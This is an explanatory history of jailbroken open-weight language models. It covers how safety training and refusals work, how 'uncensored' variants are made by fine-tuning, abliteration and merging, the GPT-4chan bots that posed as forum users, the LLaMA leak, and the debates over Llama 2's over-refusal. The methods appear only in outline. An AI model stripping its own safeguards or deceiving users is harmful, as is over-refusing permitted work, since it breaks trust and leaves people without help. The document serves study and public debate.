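# The history of jailbroken open-weight language models, and how developers and the community responded

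## What does it mean to jailbreak a model that anyone can download?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some companies, such as Anthropic, keep their weights on their own servers, and customers use the model through a website or an app. Other developers publish the weights as files, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and alter it, even if the licence restricts this. These are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

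Developers train most open-weight models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud. Since 2023, altered versions that no longer refuse them have followed nearly every popular release. People call altering a model in this way "jailbreaking" it. They also use the word for tricking an unaltered chatbot, through the wording of a prompt, into answering a question it would normally refuse.

The freedom to alter a model, which lets people remove its refusals, is also the main reason for publishing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science with over 100 contributing experts, notes that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, far more than most researchers or small companies can pay. With published weights, they can study a finished model, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run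 it without sending confidential data to someone else's server.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes both for the models that Meta released in July 2023. Meta first trained a base model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Meta then trained the base model further on conversations to produce a chat model, which follows instructions and replies as an assistant would.

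Safety training is the part of a chat model's later training that teaches it to refuse. At Meta, annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw unsafe answers, along with the answers the model should give, and Meta trained the model to imitate these examples. After a few thousand examples, Meta switched to feedback. Annotators compared several answers to the same prompt and picked the safest. Meta used their choices to train a separate model to score answers, then trained the chat model to give answers that scored highly. Engineers also added a short instruction to be responsible before risky prompts, collected the model's answers, and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

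Touvron and colleagues show a model's answers to one prompt before and after this feedback training. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote it. The later version wrote that the request was unethical and potentially illegal, and suggested honest ways of writing to people instead.

These safety training steps change how likely the model is to give each answer. They aren't meant to delete what the base model learned from its training text, which Meta had avoided filtering aggressively, partly so that the model would stay useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. The same weights produce refusals and all other answers, and no separate component checks whether the user has permission. Further training or a direct edit of the weights can therefore make refusals unlikely again. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter that blocks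 an answer before the user sees it, but the filter is separate from the weights, so people who download them don't get it.

### Refusal, over-refusal and the unlocked answer

Over-refusal is when a chat model refuses a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer might ask how to kill a process, meaning how to stop a frozen program. A badly adjusted model refuses to answer, just as it would if asked how to kill a person, while a well-adjusted model refuses only the question about killing a person.

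Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, built a test from such pairs, including "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". It has 250 safe questions of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. They gave it to the largest Llama 2 chat model with Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation). The model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned of a "harmful and illegal request". It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in an obviously safe setting, such as a video game.

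They attribute the refusals to the model overreacting to particular words. If "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe examples during safety training, the model may have learned to refuse prompts containing the word, regardless of their meaning. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

The 38% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users met a refusal, because Röttger and colleagues wrote their questions to look alarming. Touvron and colleagues at Meta measured a rate of about 0.05% on ordinary requests. They found a much higher rate on 210 deliberately borderline prompts, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet, and the rate rose as they added more safety data. Both groups describe the same fault, but how much it bothered people depended on what they asked about.

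The same test shows that a model's habit of refusing can be easy to weaken. When Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt and left the weights unchanged, full refusals of safe questions fell from 38% to 14%. But the model did not fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe questions, with or without the system prompt. These questions were asked plainly, with no attempt to trick the model.

Suppressing a model's refusals in general affects justified refusals as well as mistaken ones. The altered model will tell a programmer how to kill a process, but it will usually also answer a question about how to kill a person. Removing only the mistaken refusals is harder.

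### Two things called jailbreaking

A prompt jailbreak is wording that gets an unaltered model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request presented as fiction. The weights stay the same, so the effect lasts only for that conversation, and other users still get the usual refusals unless they use similar wording. Prompt jailbreaks work on both closed and open models. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made progress against attempts to bypass safeguards, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. A company with a closed model can at least respond to each new jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter.

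An unlocked variant is a published copy of a model that someone has altered so that it seldom refuses. Its makers usually describe it as "uncensored". Because the change is in the weights, it applies in every conversation without any special wording from the user. Once one skilled person has made the variant, thousands of others can download it without needing that skill. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, lists 3,471 original unlocked models on Hugging Face, a large hosting site for AI models. Other users had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average. A familiar kind of repackaging is compression, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on an ordinary computer.

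People make unlocked variants in three broad ways. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a small set of examples in which the assistant answers instead of refusing. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress refusal, without retraining. Merging blends the weights of a chat model with those of a related model that refuses less.

Refusals can also weaken unintentionally. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks. A business that adapts a model to its own documents may not notice, because the model still does well on the tasks the business tests.

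Another route is to start from the base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse requests. Many developers publish it alongside the chat model, as Meta did with Llama 2 at three sizes, and anyone can train it into an assistant with whatever examples they like. Touvron and colleagues, who developed Llama 2, wrote that the base model needs additional safety measures before anyone deploys it.

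A base model can have refusals to remove, even though its developer has not deliberately trained it to refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that several base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests. One possible cause is that recent training text contains chatbot conversations, including refusals, which base models then imitate. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests, according to an author's comment under the post. When a sentence describing a polite and helpful assistant came first, Pythia refused every harmful request, often clumsily. A base model continues the text it is given, and a refusal is a likely continuation for a polite assistant, so the model's refusals depend heavily on how the text begins.

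### Why a developer cannot take a release back

When a company runs a closed model, every user's request goes to weights that the company controls. If someone finds a new prompt jailbreak, the company can change the model within a day, and the change reaches all users whether or not they want it. The company can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

Published weights give the developer none of this. Each download is a complete, working copy that needs no further contact with its source. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released its own open-weight models in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss model card*, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI chose the name "model card" over its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around these models and might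 have to supply the safeguards. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper likewise describes safeguards run by the provider as "no longer universally enforceable", as quoted by Help Net Security.

A developer can still publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and people who prefer the old behaviour have good reason not to. The Llama 2 system prompt is a small example. Meta stopped recommending it after criticism from Röttger's group and others, but this was only advice to users, and software with the old prompt built in would go on using it until somebody edited it out. Hosting sites can delete a model, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that copies spread quickly after a release.

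The same permanence attracts legitimate users. A laboratory that builds on downloaded weights knows the model will not change by next year, and no company can withdraw it in the middle of a study.

When anyone can download a model, its developer has to make the important decisions before release and consider how others might modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A test that records only how often the chat model refuses does not measure that harm. The same document estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so the models that developers release and cannot take back are now much more capable than Llama 2 was.

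### Open-weight and open source

News reports and company announcements often call these models "open source", but for most of them the term is wrong, or at least disputed. Open-source software is software that anyone may use, study, modify and share, and whose source code is available. A developer that publishes only a model's weights releases the result of training but withholds the code and data that produced it.

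The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, announced a definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the training code, and all the training data they can legally share, with a description of the rest. According to the FAQ to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia and OLMo, two models from research institutes, met it, and that Llama 2 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, did not. Llama's licence also has restrictions that open source software would not carry, including an acceptable use policy that lists uses the developer forbids.

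The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI was controversial from the start (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it far too weak. He argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers keep the data secret makes no sense. The Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use its training data, and that requiring developers to share all of it would shut out fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing patient records.

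The history of unlocking supports the Open Source Initiative on that narrow point. People who remove refusals start from the weights, and they have done so with many models whose training data they never saw. In a separate explainer, the Initiative complains that weights alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". That is a serious limit for anyone trying to understand or rebuild a model, but superficial changes are often enough to remove its refusals. An acceptable use policy may forbid the result, and a developer can try to enforce it in court, but the policy has no technical effect on the downloaded file.

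## What happened with the first open models, up to the LLaMA leak and the first "uncensored" versions?

The first widely discussed open-weight language models were base models, which had not been trained to refuse requests, so disputes about them concerned who should have the weights and what people did with them. Refusals spread among open models in 2023, largely as a side effect of researchers and hobbyists training Meta's LLaMA on answers generated by OpenAI's ChatGPT. People made the first well-known "uncensored" models by leaving those refusals out of the training data.

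### GPT-2 and the first dispute over weights

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It was trained on 8 million web pages and could continue an invented news story for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it would not release the trained model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version instead, and also withheld the training data and training code.

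GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests, so a person who wanted an insulting paragraph could give it an insulting opening and let it continue. OpenAI's main safeguard was therefore to control who had the weights. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

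Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction to the decision among academics who work on language processing as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many also complained that they could not easily check OpenAI's results. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision as practice for more dangerous research, even if GPT-2 itself posed little risk.

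The most developed case against OpenAI came from Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished technologies that destroy, such as engineered viruses, from technologies that deceive. He argued that society can protect itself from the destructive kind only by restricting access, but that deception loses most of its power once the public knows it is possible. Stalin could erase executed rivals from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren do the same, but it did little damage because everyone had heard of it.

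Zhang also thought GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be dangerous. For example, the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story had one horn and later four. He softened this claim after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong page of samples and that typical output was closer in quality to the showcase. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

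In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the full weights. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

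Partner universities used the time to run tests. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure does not measure the model's output without human selection. At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and each version produced propaganda for its ideology. GPT-2 had no safeguards to bypass, so the researchers needed only the model's weights and a set of example texts.

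OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway. People surveyed by Cornell had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

It is hard to judge how much the delay achieved. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET recounts that Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced he would publish his replica in defiance of OpenAI's policy, then changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others. Another team released a replica, OpenGPT-2, before the end of August and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something equivalent. In 2019 that meant people without the skill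 or money to train their own, including casual spammers and many researchers with small budgets, but not well-funded propagandists, who had other options.

### GPT-4chan

Three years later, one person used an open model to do much of what OpenAI had worried about. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, took GPT-J, a base model from EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, and fine-tuned it on an existing collection of posts from /pol/. This is the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racism and conspiracy theories are common. The collection held 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022). Kilcher named the result GPT-4chan and said in his video that it "perfectly encapsulated" the board's offensiveness, nihilism and trolling.

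He then connected the model to a bot that posted on /pol/ as if it were an ordinary user, and later added nine more. Over two 24-hour periods, the ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts, roughly a tenth of everything on the board. Users started threads to work out who was behind the posts. Some suspected a government agent or a team, and some doubted that it was a bot because it replied so sensibly to other users. Its blank posts finally revealed that it was a bot. Real users often post a picture without text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add a picture. Mellor reports that users kept accusing one another of being bots even after Kilcher switched his bots off.

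Kilcher released his video about the project on 3 June 2022. Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the GPT-4chan Controversy* (The Gradient, 2022) is the fullest account of what followed. Along with the video, Kilcher published the trained model on the website Hugging Face, where people could try it. He also published code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. In his notes on the model, he warned that it was very likely to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic text, and strongly recommended that nobody deploy it without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits.

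Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, alerted a Hugging Face employee the same day. She objected that Kilcher had experimented on people, many of them minors or members of the groups that the posts insulted, without telling them or asking for their consent. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved it. In a comment on Hugging Face, quoted in a Verge report that the AI Incident Database preserves, she wrote that there was nothing wrong with making and testing such a model. Her main concern was that anyone could download it.

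Kilcher called the project a prank. He said that users of /pol/ expect bots and foul language, and that the worst they had suffered was confusion about why somebody from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. He repeatedly asked for a concrete example of harm from GPT-4chan, or at least a likely harm that someone could not cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple text-matching script. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, answered that the bots had reinforced the board's views and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Another critic compared Kilcher to a polluter who asks to see the particular case of lung cancer his smoke caused.

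None of these critics could identify a victim, and Kilcher was right that GPT-J was already public. Kurenkov made a narrower argument that did not depend on a victim. In May 2022, someone who wanted a hate-speech bot had to find the data, learn how to fine-tune a model and pay for the computing. In June, that person could download the finished model and the code to run it, and only had to write the code for posting. Kilcher replied that posting was the real obstacle, since most websites require accounts and 4chan had blocked him. They disagreed about how much work he had saved other people, which nobody measured.

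Kilcher also claimed to have found that training on 4chan made a model more truthful. GPT-4chan had scored slightly higher than GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov gave a more mundane explanation. All of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test, because they had absorbed the misconceptions that it offers as wrong answers. Training a model further on a narrow body of text can make it forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly, which raises its score. Mellor notes that Kilcher himself conceded that the result might reflect the test's shortcomings.

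Hugging Face changed its position several times within a few days. Kilcher had contacted the company before he published the model. Lewis Tunstall, an employee, later said that a "gating" feature, which restricts who can download a model, had not been ready, and that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. At first Hugging Face kept the model up. In a comment quoted in the blog post *The worst AI ever*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained that the notes and the video gave clear warnings, and that the company had switched off the tool for trying the model in a browser. On 7 June he announced that engineers had rushed out a first version of gating that morning. Soon afterwards, the company blocked access altogether. In a notice on the page, it said that it was misuse to generate harmful content with the model, such as hate speech or spam, on websites that prohibit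 bots.

By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan over 1,400 times. Several of them posted copies elsewhere and shared the links on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News.

Kurenkov found that users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum generally responded well to the project, while those on Hugging Face and LessWrong were mostly critical. Some of Kilcher's defenders thought it was useful to illustrate the danger, and others resented "safety people" telling a researcher what he could do. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which hundreds of researchers and developers signed.

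Kurenkov thought Kilcher could have taken an obvious middle course by sharing the model with researchers who wrote to him, as he had offered to do with the logs of the bots' conversations. Eight months later, Meta tried something similar with a far more capable model.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Anyone could get the code for running them, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The models attracted a lot of interest because they were small for their ability. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most standard benchmarks, and a smaller model can run on much cheaper hardware.

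The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of the weights. Torrent users download files directly from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. The same day, someone proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, where Meta published the code. A similar proposal the next day linked to copies on Hugging Face.

Meta responded with takedown requests, neither of which affected the torrent. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove the copies, calling them "unauthorized distribution", and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta filed a copyright complaint against a GitHub project with a script for downloading the weights from another site, and GitHub removed the project the next day.

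Something similar had happened the year before with Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model. Its developer, Stability AI, first let people use it on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI had done better in 2019. It shared the full GPT-2 with four partner organisations for study, and when it reported on this on 20 August, nobody had yet publicly released a language model of that size. OpenGPT-2, which appeared later that month, was a replica built by another team, not a leaked copy. Meta, however, went beyond a few chosen partners and invited applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and company laboratories around the world, and each approved copy was another opportunity for a leak.

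Some commentators expected the leak to bring more convincing spam. Others were delighted that they could run a capable language model cheaply at home. Several people, including the programmer Simon Willison, compared the moment to the release of Stable Diffusion, after which volunteers had quickly built many tools and techniques around the model. LLaMA soon had a similar following, which put much of its effort into making the model chat.

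### How ChatGPT's refusals got into other models

To turn LLaMA into a chat model, a developer had to train it on many thousands of instructions paired with good answers. Paying people to write those answers was expensive, and it was cheaper to have one of OpenAI's models write them. Stanford University's Alpaca, one of the first chat models built on LLaMA, was trained on such machine-written examples and approached the abilities of an OpenAI model at modest cost. Vicuna and WizardLM followed.

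In his essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who later made the Dolphin series of models, explained that some of the collected answers were refusals because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests. A model trained on those answers learned which requests to refuse and how to phrase the refusals. It therefore picked up OpenAI's policy on what to answer, even if its developers had no policy of their own.

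Hartford gave an example from WizardLM's training data. The instruction set up a spy story and asked for a way to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, a word puzzle of the kind found in children's books. The recorded answer declined to assist with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". WizardLM was therefore trained on a case of over-refusal, and more examples like it would have taught the model to refuse requests that mention spying.

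To make WizardLM-Uncensored, Hartford removed the refusals from the training examples, along with answers he considered biased or moralising, and trained LLaMA on the rest. LLaMA had never had safety training, so he had none to undo. He adapted his method from earlier work on Vicuna, which he credited. He published WizardLM-Uncensored in three sizes, together with a version of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna. His essay lists LLaMA but not Llama 2 among the available base models, which suggests that he wrote it between the leak and July 2023.

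There was little evidence of how well it worked. Hartford tried a request for obscene insults that ChatGPT had refused, and wrote that readers would find his model "much more compliant". He did not print its reply, and one reader complained about the omission. The published notes for the largest version, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, report scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not how often the model still refused.

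### Hartford's case for uncensored models, and the replies

Hartford thought it was plainly good for a public chatbot to resist explaining how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and he noted that refusals protect the company running the service from legal and political trouble. But he argued that people should also be able to get models without refusals, and he gave four reasons.

He argued first that ChatGPT's behaviour reflected American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive slant, and that every model trained on its answers spread those preferences to people who had no say in them. He thought that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved a model of their own. Even if there were one correct set of values, he wrote, there was no reason it should be OpenAI's. WizardLM gives this argument some support, because its refusals came from another company's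 decisions. But an uncensored model only removes those refusals, and a group that wants a model with its own values needs to replace them with different ones.

Hartford's answer to that problem was composability. He wanted a model's values to be a separate layer that each community could choose and add for itself, and he argued that this required a starting model that followed instructions but had no values built in. The notes for WizardLM-30B-Uncensored state the same purpose. This makes the uncensored model an unfinished product, but most people who download a model will never train it, and Hartford published his in a form that anyone could use immediately, with a warning that it had no guardrails. A blank starting point also isn't strictly necessary, because further training can change the values of a model that already refuses. It may be more convenient, since the person adding new rules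 doesn't have to undo someone else's.

Hartford also listed legitimate uses that refusals obstruct. A novelist needs villains who murder and torture, as characters in *Game of Thrones* do. Adults may want erotic role-play, which he defended as legal whether or not others approve. A person may be curious about how a bomb works without intending to build one. The case for fiction is strong, because chat models do refuse harmless requests that involve violent subjects, as the XSTest results for Llama 2 later showed. The bomb example is harder to defend, because a model usually cannot tell a curious reader from someone planning an attack and would give both the same answer. Hartford had written a few paragraphs earlier that spreading such instructions was not a worthy goal.

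His simplest argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He saw no reason why a program on his own machine should argue with him when a toaster or a knife does not. He added that responsibility stays with the user, as it does with a car or a lighter.

This is a good argument for letting people alter their own copies, but publishing an altered copy also equips strangers. Oakden-Rayner had drawn much the same line a year earlier, when she accepted the making of GPT-4chan but objected to the open download. Hartford's comparison with knives and cars partly answers this objection, since shops sell both to strangers and society blames the person who misuses them. But the comparison only addresses whom to blame after something has gone wrong. It doesn't show whether the release made the harm more likely, and in 2023 there was little evidence about that either way.

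Hartford expected hostility, and told anyone who opposed the existence of uncensored models that they were not "very interesting, nuanced, or complex" and were probably on the wrong blog. Most of the readers who commented under the essay thanked him, and one wanted an uncensored model for programming. The angriest mocked him for citing Fox News while claiming to be on the side of truth, and said that his arguments about justice were cover for wanting erotic role-play, which he had openly named as a legitimate use.

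A more careful reader asked how Hartford had decided which answers were biased. The reader wrote that refusals are fairly easy to recognise but biased answers are not, and that someone who removes the answers he considers biased may only be replacing one bias with his own. The question matters to Hartford's argument about culture, because he was offering his model as a neutral base for others to build on. He had no measurements of WizardLM's political leanings before and after the change with which to answer it.

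## What happened when Meta released a model trained to refuse, and Mistral one that was not?

The refusals that Hartford cut from WizardLM's training data came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of models. Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse requests according to its own rules. Ten weeks later Mistral AI, a new French company, released a competing model without any moderation. Many users thought Llama 2 refused too much, and protesters thought Meta should not have published its weights. Mistral drew criticism for a chatbot that answered questions about murder and ethnic cleansing.

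### Llama 2 and its conditions

Meta had approved applicants for the first LLaMA case by case. For Llama 2 it used a request form, and EnterpriseAI (2023) received a download link within two hours of filling it in. Businesses could now use the models for free. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, contrasted Meta with OpenAI, which used to publish its models and then decided that doing so was "just not wise". Meta did not offer a chat window, so people had to chat with Llama 2 on another company's website or set up the software themselves.

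Touvron and colleagues report that more than 350 people tried to draw harmful answers from the models before the release. The testers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, and they tried hypothetical questions, misspelled requests and long conversations. Meta used the prompts that succeeded as training data, then let the testers try again. At first, each tester found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that drew a forbidden answer from the smallest model. After several rounds, this fell to 0.45. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it enough.

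The training made the chat models much less likely to write toxic text. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful text about groups of people, the largest base model Meta published wrote something toxic 24.6% of the time. The chat model made from it, which Meta also published, did so 0.01% of the time.

Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 also accepted a licence and an acceptable use policy. Ollama, a service that supplies models to run on personal computers, reproduces both in full. The policy forbade using the models for violence, fraud, spam, weapons development, military purposes and unlicensed medical practice, among other things. Under the licence, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that the release was not fully open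 source but was far more open than other releases of leading models in the previous few years.

Neither document expressly forbids removing the refusals, and the licence lets people modify the models and publish the results. Meta could argue that someone who publishes an unlocked copy breaks a promise not to "allow others to use" Llama 2 for forbidden purposes, but the policy mainly covers what people do with a model, not how often it refuses. Meta gave an email address for reporting breaches, and if it found one, it could end the person's licence and require them to delete their copies. *Meta's double-headed Llama*, in Axios, warned at the release that Meta might struggle to hold users to the policy, partly because they could run Llama 2 on their own devices.

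Meta also published a Responsible Use Guide for developers building products on Llama 2. It advised them to look for risks at every stage, from the training data to the filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and to give users a way to report bad answers. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), an analysis from an American think tank, called the guide a good discussion but "frustratingly inspecific", and recommended adding worked examples. It also said Meta had written too little about giving each product a narrow purpose. A chatbot that only compares colleges, for example, can turn away every other question, so its developer doesn't have to foresee every harmful one. This advice is useful to developers who want a safe product, but those who want a model without refusals have no reason to follow it.

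### One refusal in 2,000

Meta reported that its model wrongly refused 0.05% of the requests in its helpfulness dataset, or one ordinary request in 2,000. Some early users did not believe the figure, and within about a week of the release they had collected refusals that seemed absurd. In one, the model would not speak Arabic because of the language's history and associations. That example came from another company's website, and nobody established whether the model would do the same elsewhere. But Meta had published similar examples itself. In one, a version with more safety training refused to say what "sex in a pan" tastes like, although a version with less safety training had recognised the dessert as food.

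The figure and the complaints can both be accurate, because few ordinary requests contain the alarming words that triggered Llama 2's mistaken refusals, but a novelist writing about a murder uses them often. Meta may also have overlooked programmers, since the roughly 4,000 prompts it used to compare its models' helpfulness with competitors' included no coding questions.

Meta and its users also disagreed about which refusals were wrong. Touvron and colleagues counted a refusal as false only if the request was legitimate, and Meta defined legitimate requests narrowly. In one of its published training examples, a person asks for a brutal roast of themselves, with swearing. The assistant declines because vulgar language is "never acceptable" and suggests constructive feedback instead. In another, someone asks for a silly guide to convincing people that the moon landing was faked, and the model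 refuses to spread misinformation, which Touvron and colleagues present as an example of a safer answer. Many users would call both answers over-refusal, but a model that gave them would be doing what Meta had trained it to do.

Llama 2 also annoyed people in ways that a count of refusals doesn't capture. It often answered a question but added excessive warnings, or criticized the user for asking. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far" and that users might see too many safety details.

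The complaints are biased, since people post the funniest or most infuriating answers and not the thousands of normal ones. They show that Llama 2 gave some ridiculous refusals, but not how often. Nobody published the rate of such refusals among the requests people actually sent after its release, which would have settled the argument.

### Unlocked copies, and users who wanted more

People were soon sharing "uncensored" versions of Llama 2. George Sung and Jarrad Hope made one of the best known, and Ollama says they followed the process in Hartford's essay. Hartford had started from a base model. If Sung and Hope did the same, they never had to undo Meta's safety training, and the months of testing on the chat models would not have affected their version.

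Ollama offers the smaller of their two models as a 3.8-gigabyte compressed copy that needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The model's Ollama page lists 168,000 downloads. The Llama 2 licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the licence text, so this "uncensored" model comes with Meta's terms, including the long list of forbidden uses.

By early August 2023, a user who had downloaded an early "uncensored" version of Llama 2 was complaining that it was almost as restricted as the original. He guessed that about 95% of the censorship remained. It had refused to answer his questions about making a bomb and breaking into a car, with the usual explanation that these things were illegal. Another user suspected that compressing the model had caused the problem and suggested telling its makers. Others recommended different models, including one built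 on the first LLaMA.

Nobody in that discussion worked out why the model still refused. Its makers may have missed some refusals in the training examples, or the base model may already have refused some requests, as other base models do. "Uncensored" described what the makers were trying to do. Many of these first versions came without any measurement of how often they refused, so users had to find out for themselves.

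In October 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported that they had spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters.

Some people blamed Meta's caution for the demand for unlocked copies. They argued that a model that refuses too many harmless questions drives harmless users to those copies, so very strict safety training could make open models less safe overall. This is plausible, since a person who only wants help with a crime novel ends up with a model that will also help with real crimes. That person probably won't misuse it, but more demand gives people more reason to make such models and keep them available. The argument depends on why people downloaded unlocked copies, though, and in 2023 there was hardly any evidence about that. Some would have wanted them even if Llama 2 had answered every harmless question,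 including those who agreed with Hartford that a program on their own computer should not argue with them.

### The protest against "irreversible proliferation"

On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop publishing its models' weights. One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", according to DailyAI. The organiser, Holly Elmore, had worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In a press notice for the event, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she called the releases "irreversible proliferation", because Meta could not recall the weights if a model turned out to be unsafe. She wanted governments to make companies show that a model was safe before releasing it, as they do with medicines and aircraft.

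Elmore also objected to the attitude of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. By her account, he was not worried about bad actors getting powerful AI, even superhuman AI, because other people's good AI would defeat theirs. She did not want "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI". The notice warned that people could use language models to run phishing campaigns or help plan biological attacks, and that such uses would become more dangerous as the models improved.

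When Elmore announced the protest online, she wrote that Meta's models were unsafe because anyone could remove their safety measures. A reader pointed out that this was misleading, because Meta had also published the base models, which had no safety measures to remove. Elmore answered that she had not realised this and would change her wording where she could. The press notice says both that people with the weights can strip out the safety training and that Meta had released a version without any.

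The correction makes Llama 2's refusals look less important as a barrier. But it doesn't address Elmore's main objection, to publishing the weights at all, and it gave her something else to object to. Another participant in the discussion thought the chat models were still the greater danger, because they are easier to direct towards a goal than a base model, which only continues text. A person without the skill to train a base model would find an altered chat model more useful.

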